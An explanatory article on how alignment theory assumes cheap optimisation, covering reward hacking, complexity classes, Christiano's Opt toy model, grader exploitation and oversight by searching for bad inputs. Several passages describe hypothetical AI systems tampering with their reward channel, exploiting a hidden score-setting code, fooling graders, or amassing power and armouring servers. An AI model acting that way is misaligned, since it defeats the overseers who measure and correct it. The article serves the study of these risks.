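# Computational tractability assumptions in theoretical analyses of AI alignment

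## What the assumption says and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers or users want. Theoretical researchers define an agent, an environment and an objective, then prove results about how the agent will behave. Many of these proofs concern an idealised agent, the one whose behaviour scores highest on the objective, and leave out the computation needed to find that behaviour.

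An analysis that leaves out the computation needed to find a policy implicitly assumes that an agent, or whoever trains it, can find one with a near-maximal score using little computation. This tractability assumption is almost certainly false as a claim about all possible objectives. Some theorems still need it, some need only a weaker version, and others don't need it. Dropping the assumption doesn't always make an AI system look safer, because easy search also helps the people who check the system.

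### A robot with ten rooms

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) explains its definitions with a robot that cleans a three-room house. If the house had ten rooms and the robot decided whether to clean each one, a plan would consist of ten yes-or-no choices, and there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans.

Each plan is a policy, a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The robot's situations are the ten doors. Realistic policies cover far more situations and may involve chance, so Skalse and colleagues let a policy assign probabilities to the actions available in each state of the world. A score is the number an objective assigns to a policy. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, the usual score is J(π), the expected sum of the rewards the agent collects over time by following policy π, with later rewards usually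 counting for less. The policy set contains the policies that a theorem covers or a training method chooses from, here all 1,024 plans. An optimal policy is one that no other policy in the set outscores.

Suppose the owner values each clean room at one point. The battery holds enough charge for nine rooms and the trip back to the dock. If the robot cleans all ten rooms, it stalls in the last one with its water running and floods the house, which subtracts 50 points. These values make up the true reward, which is what the designer wants. But the designer has installed only a counter that awards one point per cleaned room. This count is the proxy reward, the imperfect measure that the agent optimises. The best plan by the counter cleans all ten rooms, for a proxy score of 10 and a true score of 10 − 50 = −40. Ten other plans each skip one room and score 9 on both measures.

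All the harm in this house comes from one plan out of 1,024, and a theorem about the optimal policy for the proxy is a theorem about that plan. A robot that falls one room short of the maximum does as well for the owner as any robot could. A definition of "near-maximal" therefore needs to include a number, and a result that holds only at the exact maximum is more fragile than one that holds anywhere within ten per cent of it. The set of available policies also matters. If the manufacturer blocks the ten-room plan, the counter matches the owner's judgement exactly on the remaining 1,023 plans.

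### Four costs

Several uses of resources are easy to confuse here. Running a plan takes the robot an afternoon, along with battery charge and water. Scoring a plan takes computation or measurement, perhaps a minute of simulation. Before anyone can simulate the afternoon, someone has to learn how long each room takes and how fast the battery drains, which may mean sending the robot round the house many times. Searching takes the computation needed to find a good plan among the 1,024.

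The tractability assumption reduces the computation needed for search to nearly zero and doesn't change the other three requirements. "Nearly zero" usually means a small multiple of the computation needed to score one policy. With n binary choices, brute force has to score 2ⁿ policies, which is 1,024 for ten choices. For a hundred choices, a computer that scored a billion policies a second would need about 40 trillion years. Opt, the imaginary box in Paul Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, would return the best policy using roughly as much computation as a hundred scorings.

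Search can be easy even when there are many possible plans. The counter adds up its points room by room, so the robot can decide whether to clean each room separately and reach the proxy's maximum after ten decisions. Search gets harder when the choices interact. If the rooms take different amounts of time to clean and the robot must use up its charge exactly, then whether it should clean the attic depends on its choices for the other nine rooms.

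### Assumptions that travel with it

Unlimited computing power is a stronger assumption than search that takes little compute, because it makes every computation feasible, including a search nested inside the scoring of another search. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that Opt cannot be used inside the function it is maximising. A designer can therefore use Opt to find the input on which a given policy does worst, but not to find directly the policy whose worst case is best.

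The reference entry *unbounded analysis* uses that term only for the study of programs that would need an unphysically large computer. It lists other idealisations separately as "unrealism": an agent that knows its environment perfectly, can simulate it in full, can think while the environment stays still, and interacts with it only through sensors and motors. Usage elsewhere is looser. The companion entry *bounded agent* puts limited computing power, noisy sensors and imperfect knowledge under one label, so a theorem about "bounded agents" could assume any of these limits.

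Knowing the environment is separate from being able to search through plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies agents that plan inside a world model, an internal picture of how actions change the world. Roughly, a model is exploitable if one policy scores strictly higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. A robot with a wrong figure for its battery could search all 1,024 plans without error and still strand itself.

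A proof may also assume unlimited data. In the discussion under Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a commenter mentions proofs that reinforcement learning converges to optimal policies given infinite model capacity, compute and data. These are three separate assumptions, and a theorem may use one without the others.

A training run can also miss high-scoring policies because the model never tries them, a problem unrelated to how much computation is needed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer could argue that a system is safe when it has been trained by debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Among the things the developer would have to show is an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model is not missing substantial reward. Most theorems assume something like this, but the sketch treats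 it as a premise that needs its own support.

### Oracles and complexity classes

Computer scientists describe how hard a search is by sorting problems into complexity classes, which are sets of problems solvable within a stated limit on time, memory or interaction. The classes below contain yes-or-no questions, and their limits restrict how fast the resources needed can grow with the question's length, n. The class P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential time allows 2ⁿ steps, or 2 raised to a fixed power of n. In *P ?= NP*, a survey of the field's central open problem, Aaronson (2017) defends treating polynomial time as efficient, partly because experience shows that most of the problems in P that people care about have linear, quadratic or cubic algorithms.

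| Class | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Questions a computer can answer in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time | Do some of these rooms have cleaning times that add up to exactly the battery's charge? |
| MA | Like NP, except that the checker may toss coins and may err with small probability | Does this long algebraic formula have an equivalent of at most k symbols? (The checker plugs random numbers into both.) |
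| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a quick check succeeds?", and their complements | Is there a cleaning plan that scores at least 8 whichever doors the family leaves shut? |
| PSPACE | Questions a computer can answer with polynomial memory and any amount of time | Who wins from this position in Go on an n × n board, if the game must end after polynomially many moves? |
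| EXP | Questions a computer can answer in exponential time | Who wins from this position in n × n chess, with no limit on the number of moves? |
| NEXP | Questions where every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time | Can three colours fill a network of 2ⁿ points, described by a short program, so that no neighbours match? |

An oracle is a hypothetical black box that answers a fixed kind of question in one step. Theorists use it to study what would follow if they had one. For example, with an oracle for NP, one can find a best plan for the robot's ten doors. The counter's scores run from 0 to 10, so repeated halving finds the maximum score with at most four questions of the form "does any plan score at least K?" One can then ask whether some plan with that score cleans the first room, fix the answer, and do the same for each remaining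 room. These ten questions determine a whole plan, for a total of at most fourteen, and the method also works when the choices interact. Aaronson gives the general argument for why a box that finds the best input has about the same power as an oracle for NP, provided that scoring is quick.

Anyone can confirm that a nine-room plan scores 9. Confirming that it is the best plan means showing that no other plan scores higher, and in general nobody knows a short proof of that.

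### What is proved, and what hardness means

Each class in the table contains the one before it, but nobody has proved that any two neighbours differ, including P and NP. However, P is known to differ from EXP, because a theorem from the 1960s shows that a computer with enough extra time can solve problems it could not solve before. NP differs from NEXP for a similar reason. At least one pair of neighbours from P to EXP must therefore differ, but nobody knows which. Umans, in *Complexity Theory Lectures*, expects almost all the standard classes to be distinct but thinks NP and MA are probably equal.

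The conjectures also differ in strength. If P equals NP, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy also collapses to P, and EXP equals NEXP. PSPACE might still be larger than P, so efficient algorithms for every NP problem might not be enough to determine efficiently who wins at Go on boards of any size.

The question about cleaning times and battery charge is called subset sum. It is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. This describes the worst case. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method solves every instance, but the instances that arise in practice may be easy. With a hundred rooms, cleaning times in whole minutes and a charge of 300 minutes, a program can solve the problem by filling in a table of about 30,000 entries that records which totals are possible using the first room, the first two rooms,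 and so on. The hard instances have cleaning times dozens of digits long, which don't occur in real houses.

Typical-case hardness means that instances drawn at random from a stated source are hard, which is a stronger property than worst-case hardness. Cryptography depends on it, since a cipher that is secure for only a few keys is worthless. In a 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency, John Nash conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, the average work of finding the key grows exponentially with its length. A proof that P differs from NP would not establish typical-case hardness. Accepting approximate answers does not always help either. Aaronson notes that for many NP problems, even getting within a reasonable factor of the best answer in polynomial time is impossible unless P equals NP.

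For alignment, this means that "finding the optimal policy is NP-hard" is weak evidence about any particular AI system. Aaronson points out that robots would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems to take over the world, only to have better heuristics than people. He also warns against concluding that heuristics work nearly everywhere. They seem to work that widely partly because people don't attempt searches that look hopeless. The size of a problem matters as well as how quickly the required computation grows with size. A commenter under Hubinger's post observes that a person can solve any logical satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is NP-complete, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that task is in P.

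### Questions to put to a result

Two definitions of a "hackable" proxy can disagree because only one assumes that the proxy is maximized. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if there is any pair of policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other, whether or not a search would reach those policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares an optimal policy for the proxy with a base policy, some reference behaviour such as typical human driving, and calls the proxy hackable if the optimal policy earns less true reward. If the base policy in the ten-room house is to clean five rooms, the counter is hackable under both definitions. The definitions disagree if the robot has charge to spare and the flood follows only from one particular five-room plan that is not the base policy. The counter is still hackable under the first definition, because it ranks the plan that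 causes the flood above any four-room plan. It is not hackable under the second, because its optimal plan cleans all ten rooms and earns the owner 10 points.

Tractability assumptions differ in who does the search. It may be the agent while it acts, the training process beforehand, or the designer. Sometimes no one does it, because a definition refers to an optimal policy that no one computes. In Hubinger's analysis, the models may be arbitrarily strong, while the human who trains them is limited to polynomial time and can query them like an oracle, so the models do all the harder computation.

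The assumption needs to specify whether the overseer, the person or system that checks the agent, has the same search power as the agent. With a box like Opt, the owner of the house could search for the plan on which the counter and the true reward differ most. Opt would return the ten-room plan before the robot left its dock, using roughly as much computation as ten scorings. But the owner could only specify this search if they could score the flood by the true reward, and efficient search does not provide that score.

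## Why theorists set the cost of search aside

Theorists who ignore how much computation a search takes know that the amount can be large in practice. They defend the omission as a research method, and their reasons are independent of one another. One reason is that nobody understands a problem until they could solve it with unlimited computation. Defenders of this view usually illustrate it with the history of computer chess.

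### Chess from Poe to Shannon

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed automaton that played chess in public. He concluded, correctly, that a human player was hiding inside it, partly because he believed no machine could play chess. He argued that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before, so wheels and gears can carry it out, as in Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In chess the position doesn't determine the opponent's next move, and Poe thought no fixed mechanism could cope with that.

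Poe had correctly noticed that the difficulty comes from the way possible continuations multiply. He didn't see that a machine can work out a reply to every move the opponent might make, without knowing which one the opponent will choose. Claude Shannon turned that idea into a complete procedure in 1950, in the first paper on computer chess. A finished game is worth 1 to a player for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value v(p) of an unfinished position p, for the player about to move, is the largest value of −v(q) over all the positions q that one move can reach. The minus sign is needed because v(q) is the value for the opponent, who moves next. A game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the tree of possible games is finite and the calculation eventually stops.

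No physical computer could finish a search of every line of play in chess. If each player always had 30 moves to choose from, ten moves by each side would allow 30²⁰ continuations, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. A computer that examined a billion of them a second would need about 11 trillion years. Shannon therefore turned to methods that a real machine could run, such as looking a few moves ahead and then judging the position by counting pieces. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 47 years later, after programmers had found several more ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move.

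Shannon's recipe was useless as a program, but Poe could not have begun to write a chess program without something like it. Defenders of unbounded analysis conclude that people who cannot describe a program that would solve their problem on an impossibly large computer are confused about what the work consists of. Their example is a theorist who writes about the "ideal goodness" of a chess move and gives it a Greek letter. A programmer could write the code that displays the board and reads the user's moves, but would not know how to write the function that computes goodness. Shannon's recursion defines that function. On this view, alignment is where chess programming was in 1836, because nobody knows how to write a program that would be a well-behaved AI even with unlimited computing power.

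Nobody can run a program that needs unlimited computing power, so errors that a crash or an absurd output would expose can go unnoticed. Theorists can also use the unlimited computing power to remove the part of the problem that confused them. For example, if an agent wants to build a successor that shares its goals, a theorist could let the agent simulate the successor exactly and check everything it will do. But this only works for a successor smaller than the agent, and the interesting successors are at least as capable as their makers. A related mistake is to represent the confusing part with a term that nobody knows how to compute. If an agent might damage its own hardware, a theorist could simply add a term for "the expected value of all effects on the agent's hardware".

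Defenders accept that these mistakes happen and say that one warning sign is a paper that was too easy to write. They recommend stating exactly what the bad solution left out and making it a new requirement. In the successor problem, the agent must be able to approve a successor without predicting each of its actions. Researchers worked on that version on paper for roughly nine years before anyone tried to build a running model. Existing algorithms offered no natural way to represent it. Defenders think a person who has learned to recognise when a function can't be written can get the same warning by failing to write pseudocode on a whiteboard. Precise definitions also make criticism easier. Once Marcus Hutter had fully specified AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward, critics could point out that it would try to seize control of its own reward channel, and nobody could reply that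 they had meant something else.

This answers the charge of vagueness better than the charge of error, because trying to write pseudocode helps reveal undefined quantities but does much less to reveal false beliefs about what a well-defined program would do. Poe claimed that his conclusion about the Turk could be proved mathematically, and no running chess program existed that could have shown his mistake.

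### Treating computation as the easy part

John Wentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, makes a more practical argument by comparing alignment research to planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. The driver can choose a route without thinking about petrol stations because there are plenty of them, but in an electric car the whole plan would depend on charging stations. Computing power and data are both growing fast, so Wentworth treats them like petrol stations and looks for the problems that would remain with an unlimited supply of both. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied that he regards Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on unbounded analysis, the source of the chess example, as the standard reference for such arguments.

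Wentworth extends the argument to prediction. With enough data and computation, a system could predict about as well as possible by approximating Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts using every computer program that reproduces the data so far, with more weight on shorter programs. He therefore suggests asking what would go wrong with an AI whose model of the world was that good. He also points to ordinary machine learning, where people can try algorithms until one works, but only after the usually harder work of turning a client's real objective into a prediction problem and collecting the right data.

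Growth in computing power is a better reason to assume that prediction is tractable than to assume that search is. If a program has to try every combination of yes-or-no choices, doubling its computing power lets it handle only one more choice, and a thousandfold increase lets it handle about ten more. Unlimited computation would make both prediction and search tractable, so it is easy to miss that a growing but finite supply may make only prediction tractable.

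Donald Hobson gave a different reason in his reply to Wentworth. He thought the point of assuming infinite computation was to find the parts of a problem that people can solve before the rest. He expected that efficient algorithms will usually approach some tidy ideal as their resources grow, so the ideal is a good place to start looking for them. The ideal is also often simpler. For example, brute-force search is easier to understand than backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust a neural network's internal numbers during training. Chess fits Hobson's description well, since Shannon's practical methods were cut-down versions of his impossible one.

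But an ideal method can also have problems of its own. John Maxwell raised the "malign universal prior", the worry that some of the programs Solomonoff induction considers might contain agents that would distort its predictions for their own ends. No existing algorithm shows this failure, and nobody expects to run Solomonoff induction. Maxwell asked whether any algorithm would develop such a problem as it grew, or only that one. Wentworth agreed that a problem isn't hard just because one infinite algorithm runs into it. His assumption gives designers unlimited computation without requiring them to use Solomonoff induction, so a problem they can avoid by choosing another method is easy.

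### When an impossibility result carries over

Wentworth calls this strategy problem relaxation. The theorist removes a constraint, solves the easier problem, and uses its solution as a guide to the original one. A design that works on a real computer would also work on an infinite one, so the relaxed problem cannot be harder than the original. If someone proves that no design works even with unlimited computation, no practical design works either. The method is attractive for impossibility results because the theorist doesn't have to anticipate every algorithm that engineers might invent.

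The inference depends on who gets the extra computation. Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met exchange secrets over a line that anyone can tap. As far as anyone knows, an eavesdropper would need far too much computation to derive the private key from the public one. If everyone had unlimited computation, the eavesdropper could try every key and the scheme would fail. Loosening the limits on the person trying to solve a problem makes it easier, but loosening them for an opponent as well can turn a problem with a practical solution into one with no solution.

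A misaligned agent is an opponent in this sense. A proof that no overseer can control an agent with unlimited computation for search may show only that unlimited search is dangerous. It doesn't yet apply to agents with limited computation, unless the proof would hold without the agent's extra power. Impossibility proofs about the designer are safer to apply to realistic cases. If no one could write down an adequate objective even with unlimited time to compute it, no one could do so under realistic limits.

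### Safety that does not depend on a failed search

Some theorists assume, as a precaution, that the agent can search without limit. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks designers to imagine that their AI knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If it would then cause a catastrophe, he wants them to treat that as a bug, even if an AI with those powers seems impossible. He compares it to rocket code that would crash if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the code without first asking when the planets will next line up.

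Under the test, search takes little computation, and the agent also has complete knowledge and unlimited power. This leads Yudkowsky to specific design choices. Programmers who plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button assume they will have time to press it, so he would have the AI detect the gain itself and pause until someone approves. He also prefers a narrow list of permitted plans to a list of forbidden ones, because new options are then off limits by default. He regards any search for a way past a security measure as a design error, even if everyone expects the search to find nothing.

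Suppose the cleaning robot from the ten-room house has a point counter with a forgotten maintenance code, a string of 60 binary digits that sets the score to its maximum. Anyone can test a code by typing it in, but there are 2⁶⁰ possible codes, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years. A safety argument that relies on the robot never finding the code probably holds if the robot has to search for it, but fails if the robot reads the code in an old service manual. Assuming that the robot can search without limit also covers this case, because the argument must then work even if the robot has the code.

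If the same analysis gives the owner free search, a box like Opt could find the code using roughly as much computation as 60 tries, and the owner could delete the code before switching the robot on. The owner could repeat the search until the box found no more codes and then declare the counter safe, but outside the analysis the owner has no such box.

| Robot's search | Owner's search | What happens to the maintenance code |
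|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | The owner finds it first and deletes it. |
| Free | Costly | The robot finds it, and the owner cannot rule this out beforehand. |
| Costly | Free | The owner deletes a code that the robot was unlikely to find. |
| Costly | Costly | Neither finds it by searching, but the robot may still learn it some other way. |

Ignoring the computation that search requires is a cautious assumption about the agent but an optimistic one about the overseer. The strictest test is therefore the second row, where only the agent gets this advantage and the overseer has realistic resources. Yudkowsky comes close to this test. He first assumes that every measure for containing a hostile AI will fail, then asks whether the AI would still do no harm. He allows estimates of its actual abilities only when designing fallback measures, such as putting the hardware in a cage that blocks radio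 signals. In Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, the human who queries the models benefits from their power only to the extent that the training method elicits useful answers.

Passing the strict test would be strong evidence for a design, but a developer learns less from a failure about what a particular system will do. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) recounts a conversation in which Wentworth argues that most workable plans for curing cancer involve acquiring resources in ways that would harm people. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, responded by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, yet programs already beat grandmasters without harming anyone.

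One commenter answered that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would be dangerous even if its task were to play chess, because it might amass computing power, armour its servers or drug its opponent. Ngo replied that everyone agreed about arbitrarily powerful optimisers. He wanted to know how dangerous the first AI able to do some useful task would have to be. An optimiser with unlimited search would be dangerous at almost any task, so the example did not answer his question. Others pointed out that a chess program searches only through legal moves, which its programmers can describe completely, while a plan for curing cancer has to work in the outside world. This explains why chess is safe, but not at what point tasks become dangerous. The answer to Ngo's question has to depend on how much search the task requires.

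### Separating a bad objective from weak training

The assumption also helps theorists work out what caused a failure. Suppose the owner trains the robot on the room counter, and it learns to clean eight rooms without flooding the house. The owner cannot tell whether the counter is a good measure of what they want or the training was too weak to reveal its flaw. If the theorist assumes that the robot reaches the counter's maximum, it cleans all ten rooms and floods the house, so the fault must lie in the counter. Researchers call finding an adequate objective *outer alignment* and getting the trained agent to pursue it *inner alignment*. Assuming perfect optimisation lets them study the objective alone.

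This division of labour is useful, but it can lead theorists to reject an objective for behaviour that no training run would produce. Whether to replace the counter depends on how likely training is to find the one plan that causes the flood, and the theorist has deliberately left that likelihood out of the analysis. Theorists who study oversight schemes at their optimum face the same problem, and some respond that such schemes will need guarantees that hold before training reaches the optimum.

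A defender could answer that training will eventually reach the optimum, since anyone who can recognise good plans can train a system to produce them. Two commenters on Raemon's post argued about this. The first said that it hardly matters whether one plan in a hundred is good or one in ten billion, because picking out a good plan takes about 7 bits of information (log₂ 100) in one case and about 33 in the other. He thought that developers with a reliable way to tell good plans from bad could use an optimiser to find the rare good ones.

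His critic asked how this would work if judging a plan meant thinking about it for ten hours. The critic read the odds as one in a hundred million and estimated that finding a single good example would take about 100,000 years. At one in ten billion, the expected wait is more than 11 million years. More generally, the critic said, the claim assumes away much of the P versus NP problem, because being able to check an answer quickly doesn't mean you can find one quickly. For example, a hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint. Anyone can check whether a file matches a fingerprint, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a matching file from the fingerprint alone.

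The defender replied that practical training can use more feedback than a yes or no. Researchers have taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like one, so the robot could improve long before it succeeded. People could also mark which part of a plan was bad. He also thought that P versus NP was a poor guide to machine learning. Training a neural network involves a kind of optimisation that is NP-hard in the worst case, so anyone relying on that fact would have predicted that neural networks would fail. When pressed, he restricted his claim to the large majority of machine learning problems. The critic doubted even this, pointing out that it was easy to see when a self-driving car had crashed and much harder to build one that never did.

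Under the restricted claim, how easy search is depends on whether partial success earns partial credit. A robot that cleans six rooms scores higher than one that cleans five, and training can use that difference to improve the robot. Training has no such help in finding the maintenance code, because a code with 59 correct digits scores the same as a random one. A theorem that assumes search takes no computation treats good cleaning and the correct code as equally easy to find. With real training methods, a flaw is a much more pressing concern if training can reach it through gradual improvements in score.

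Even a good test may not be enough when good plans are rare. Another commenter considered a test that wrongly passes one harmful plan in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, about 10,000 good plans pass for each harmful one. If there are 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for every good one, 10⁴⁴ harmful plans pass for each good one. The defender proposed combining several checks. In the second case, nine independent checks of this quality would pass only one harmful plan for every 10,000 good ones. But the commenter doubted that the checks would be independent, and adding checks doesn't help if the same deception fools all of them.

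### Turner's objection to maximising a grader

Alex Turner asks why anyone would build an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan, whereas the critics discussed so far ask whether an agent could find it. He describes a common design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. If the actor's only goal is a high grade, it benefits from any plan that fools the grader, and Turner doesn't expect anyone to build a grader that can't be fooled.

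The difficulty gets worse as the actor considers more plans. Suppose a person picks the best-looking of three equally good plans, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the chosen plan will look 0.85 points better than it is. With a million plans, the gap is about 4.9 points. Errors like these grow slowly, but Turner is concerned with much larger ones. A vast set of plans may include a message that persuades a human grader to write down an enormous number, and an exhaustive search would find it.

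Turner attributes this to the design. He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard, and two versions of that child. One cares about whatever she would evaluate as hard work, and the other cares about working hard. They behave alike when young, but as they become more capable, the first looks for weaknesses in the mother's judgement, while the second has no reason to. Both evaluate plans, and both may have learned from her praise. Turner concludes that training a network with a grader doesn't by itself produce an agent that wants high grades, and that theorists shouldn't treat maximisation over all possible plans as a neutral picture of intelligence.

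Some defenders of grading hope that the grader can improve along with the actor, since judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner answered that judging stops being easier when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to defeat it. Another critic objected that Turner was comparing an imperfect grader with a perfectly instilled goal, when developers are unlikely to perfect either. Turner replied that an agent's own values can be slightly wrong without the agent searching for the places where they fail. A third response was that the conflict moves inside the agent, which must now decide which plans exploit its own values and may consider a plan brilliant that its programmers would consider an exploit.

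These replies leave room for doubt about how easily developers could produce the second child, which depends on what training does in practice. But they don't show that easy search leads to exploitation. Unlimited computation would let the second child find the plan that fools its mother, but the child would also need a motive to look for it.

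## A toy model in which optimisation is nearly free

*Aligning a toy model of optimization*, a 2019 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the tractability assumption an exact form with an imaginary box called Opt. Christiano asks whether people could use Opt to build an aligned AI, or whether wide access to it would end in disaster. Both the designers and the AI benefit from the box, so any remaining difficulty must come from something other than plain search.

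### What the box does

Opt takes a program U that assigns a number to every string of n binary digits, and it returns the string with the highest number:

Opt(U) = argmax U(x), over all x in {0,1}ⁿ.

Opt takes n times as much compute as running U once. For n = 100, Opt uses the compute of 100 evaluations, while brute force needs 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. If U involves chance, Christiano suggests imagining that Opt returns a random string whose expected score is within one standard deviation of the best.

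The strings can encode programs. A one-megabyte program is a string of 8 million binary digits, so Opt would find the best program of that size in 8 million evaluations. Brute force would need 2^8,000,000 evaluations, a number about 2.4 million digits long. Used this way, Opt loosely resembles machine learning, which also looks for a program (a trained network) that scores well. But real training is a local search that improves a network through many small changes, while Opt finds the maximum directly.

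In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objected that no real algorithm could do this for every U, and Christiano agreed. A working Opt would prove that P equals NP. Designers in the toy model therefore have to treat Opt as a black box. They can choose U and read the answer, but they can't improve on the search or interrupt it.

### An unaligned AI in two calls

Christiano first uses the box to define an AI that nobody should want. The designer collects data from many sensors, including a reward channel, the input through which the AI receives its score. The designer calls Opt once to search for a program M that predicts these data well, and again to search for a policy π that earns a high reward when it interacts with M. The designer can score a candidate policy by running it inside M for a fixed number of steps and adding up the predicted rewards. If M is m bits long and π is n bits long,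 building the AI takes m evaluations of a predictor and n simulated runs.

The second search favours whatever raises the number in the channel. In the ten-room house, the channel might be the memory cell that stores the counter's points. Suppose that cleaning earns 10 points a day, but the robot could instead spend 30 days gaining control of the cell, earning nothing meanwhile, and then award itself 100 points a day. Over T days, cleaning earns 10T points and tampering earns 100(T − 30), so tampering earns more if T is more than 33⅓. Over 30 days, cleaning earns 300 points and tampering earns none. Over a year, cleaning earns 3,650 points and tampering earns 33,500, so Opt will return the tampering policy if M predicts these results.

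This is why Christiano worries most about a long time horizon combined with a reward channel that is hard to influence. If the cell were easy to reach, the robot could overwrite it and would need little else. If people guard the cell, a high-scoring policy may need money, skill and influence over the guards, and a long horizon leaves time to acquire and use them. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the most obvious way for this AI to go wrong was by seizing the reward channel.

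Christiano says only that the AI *may* do this. The first call finds the best predictor of the recorded data, and if nobody has ever tampered with the cell, M may mispredict the effects of tampering.

### Matching the benchmark

The two-call AI is a benchmark for an aligned one. Christiano wants an AI that gains influence just as effectively but uses it to give people the security and resources to reflect and grow wiser, and that keeps responding to their instructions. He also wants it to be competitive, meaning that it needs few resources beyond those the benchmark uses. Ideally, this overhead would shrink to zero as a proportion of the total as the models grew more complex, and at worst it would be a constant factor. An aligned AI that needed a thousand times the resources would give developers a strong incentive to run the unaligned one.

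As Shah notes, the aligned AI has to use Opt too, because any other method would require a return to exponential search. Christiano proposes finding a second policy, π⁺, whose answers to questions reflect all of π's knowledge. If π is n bits long, and π⁺ is c bits longer and takes about as much compute to score, finding π⁺ takes n + c evaluations, an overhead of c/n. With c fixed at 1,000, the overhead is 10 per cent when π is 10,000 bits long and 0.1 per cent when it is a million bits long. People could then ask π⁺ what to do in a given situation, and so benefit from π's knowledge of how to gain influence without letting π act on it.

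Christiano lacks the program U that Opt should maximise to find π⁺. He describes "everything π knows" as roughly what an ideal reasoner would believe after learning that π earns a high reward, but he doesn't know how to turn this into a score. He would also need to show that a suitable π⁺ exists and is only slightly more complicated than π.

Wei Dai suggested ignoring competitiveness at first and allowing many more calls or much more data. If nobody could build an aligned AI even then, that would be strong evidence that a competitive one could not be built. Christiano answered that without a limit on resources, it was unclear what would count as a solution. He asked whether a fast imitation of a human would qualify, and Wei Dai guessed not, because the imitation might have selfish goals. Christiano was willing to allow a polynomial slowdown, but he wanted to keep some limit because it narrows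 the options and makes it easier to prove the task impossible.

He would welcome such a proof because it would show what a solution must look like in more realistic settings. He thought it would be only slightly bad news for machine learning, since local search may be easier to align than Opt.

### Why amplification needs too many calls

Christiano's usual proposal for machine learning is iterated amplification. A person working with many copies of the current agent supervises the training of the next agent, and the process repeats with the new agent. No single U describes the whole process, because each agent's score depends on the agent before it, so each round needs its own call to Opt. Ten rounds with n-bit policies take 10n evaluations, while the benchmark needs n. If harder tasks need more rounds, the overhead is not a constant factor.

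Christiano allowed one exception. Suppose that copies of an n/2-bit policy oversee an n-bit policy, copies of an n/4-bit policy oversee the n/2-bit policy, and so on. The total is

n + n/2 + n/4 + … < 2n.

For n = 1,024, the eleven rounds take 1,024 + 512 + … + 1 = 2,047 evaluations, compared with 11,264 if every policy had the full length. This count treats every evaluation as requiring the same computation, although each one now includes the overseers' work. The scheme also needs a group of short policies to judge a policy twice as long. Christiano thought a solution was more likely to avoid amplification.

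Local search doesn't need separate calls, because during ordinary training the current model can help compute the reward for its own next small update. Wei Dai asked how anyone would know that an update that improved the model at its task wouldn't make it a worse judge. Christiano proposed training on a mixture, perhaps half the task and half the questions that arise in judging it. He acknowledged that those questions would keep changing during training, and that the approach would work only if learning both jobs was not much harder than learning one.

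Christiano also agreed with Wei Dai that Opt corresponds to NP, while amplification and debate correspond to something higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

### Searching for a bad input

An overseer can also use Opt. Suppose the overseer has a program that returns 1 if policy π misbehaves on input x and 0 if it doesn't. One call to Opt finds an input with the highest result. If that result is 1, the overseer has found an input on which π misbehaves, and if it is 0, π does not misbehave on any input.

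This guarantee requires 100 tests for 100-bit inputs. It holds even for a policy that misbehaves only on one secret signal, which is as hard to find by chance as the robot's maintenance code. In a commenter's version of this safeguard, the designer obtains a policy by any method, searches for an input on which it behaves badly, and doesn't run it if one exists, so the worst outcome is a system that does nothing.

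A robot that never leaves its dock is safe in this sense, but the owner wants one that cleans. The designer therefore needs a useful policy with no bad input. One call to Opt can't find such a policy, because to rank policies by their worst result, U would have to search through all the inputs each time it scored a policy. With policies and inputs of 100 bits each, the computation required is as follows.

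| Search over policies | Search over inputs | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Brute force | 2²⁰⁰, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| Opt | Brute force | 100 × 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³² |
| Opt | Opt (forbidden) | 100 × 100 = 10,000 |

The last row is forbidden because U must be an ordinary program, and a program that calls Opt is not one. Deciding whether a given policy has a bad input is an NP problem, since a bad input is itself a short proof that the answer is yes. Deciding whether there is a policy with no bad input belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because even after finding a candidate policy, someone still has to rule out every bad input.

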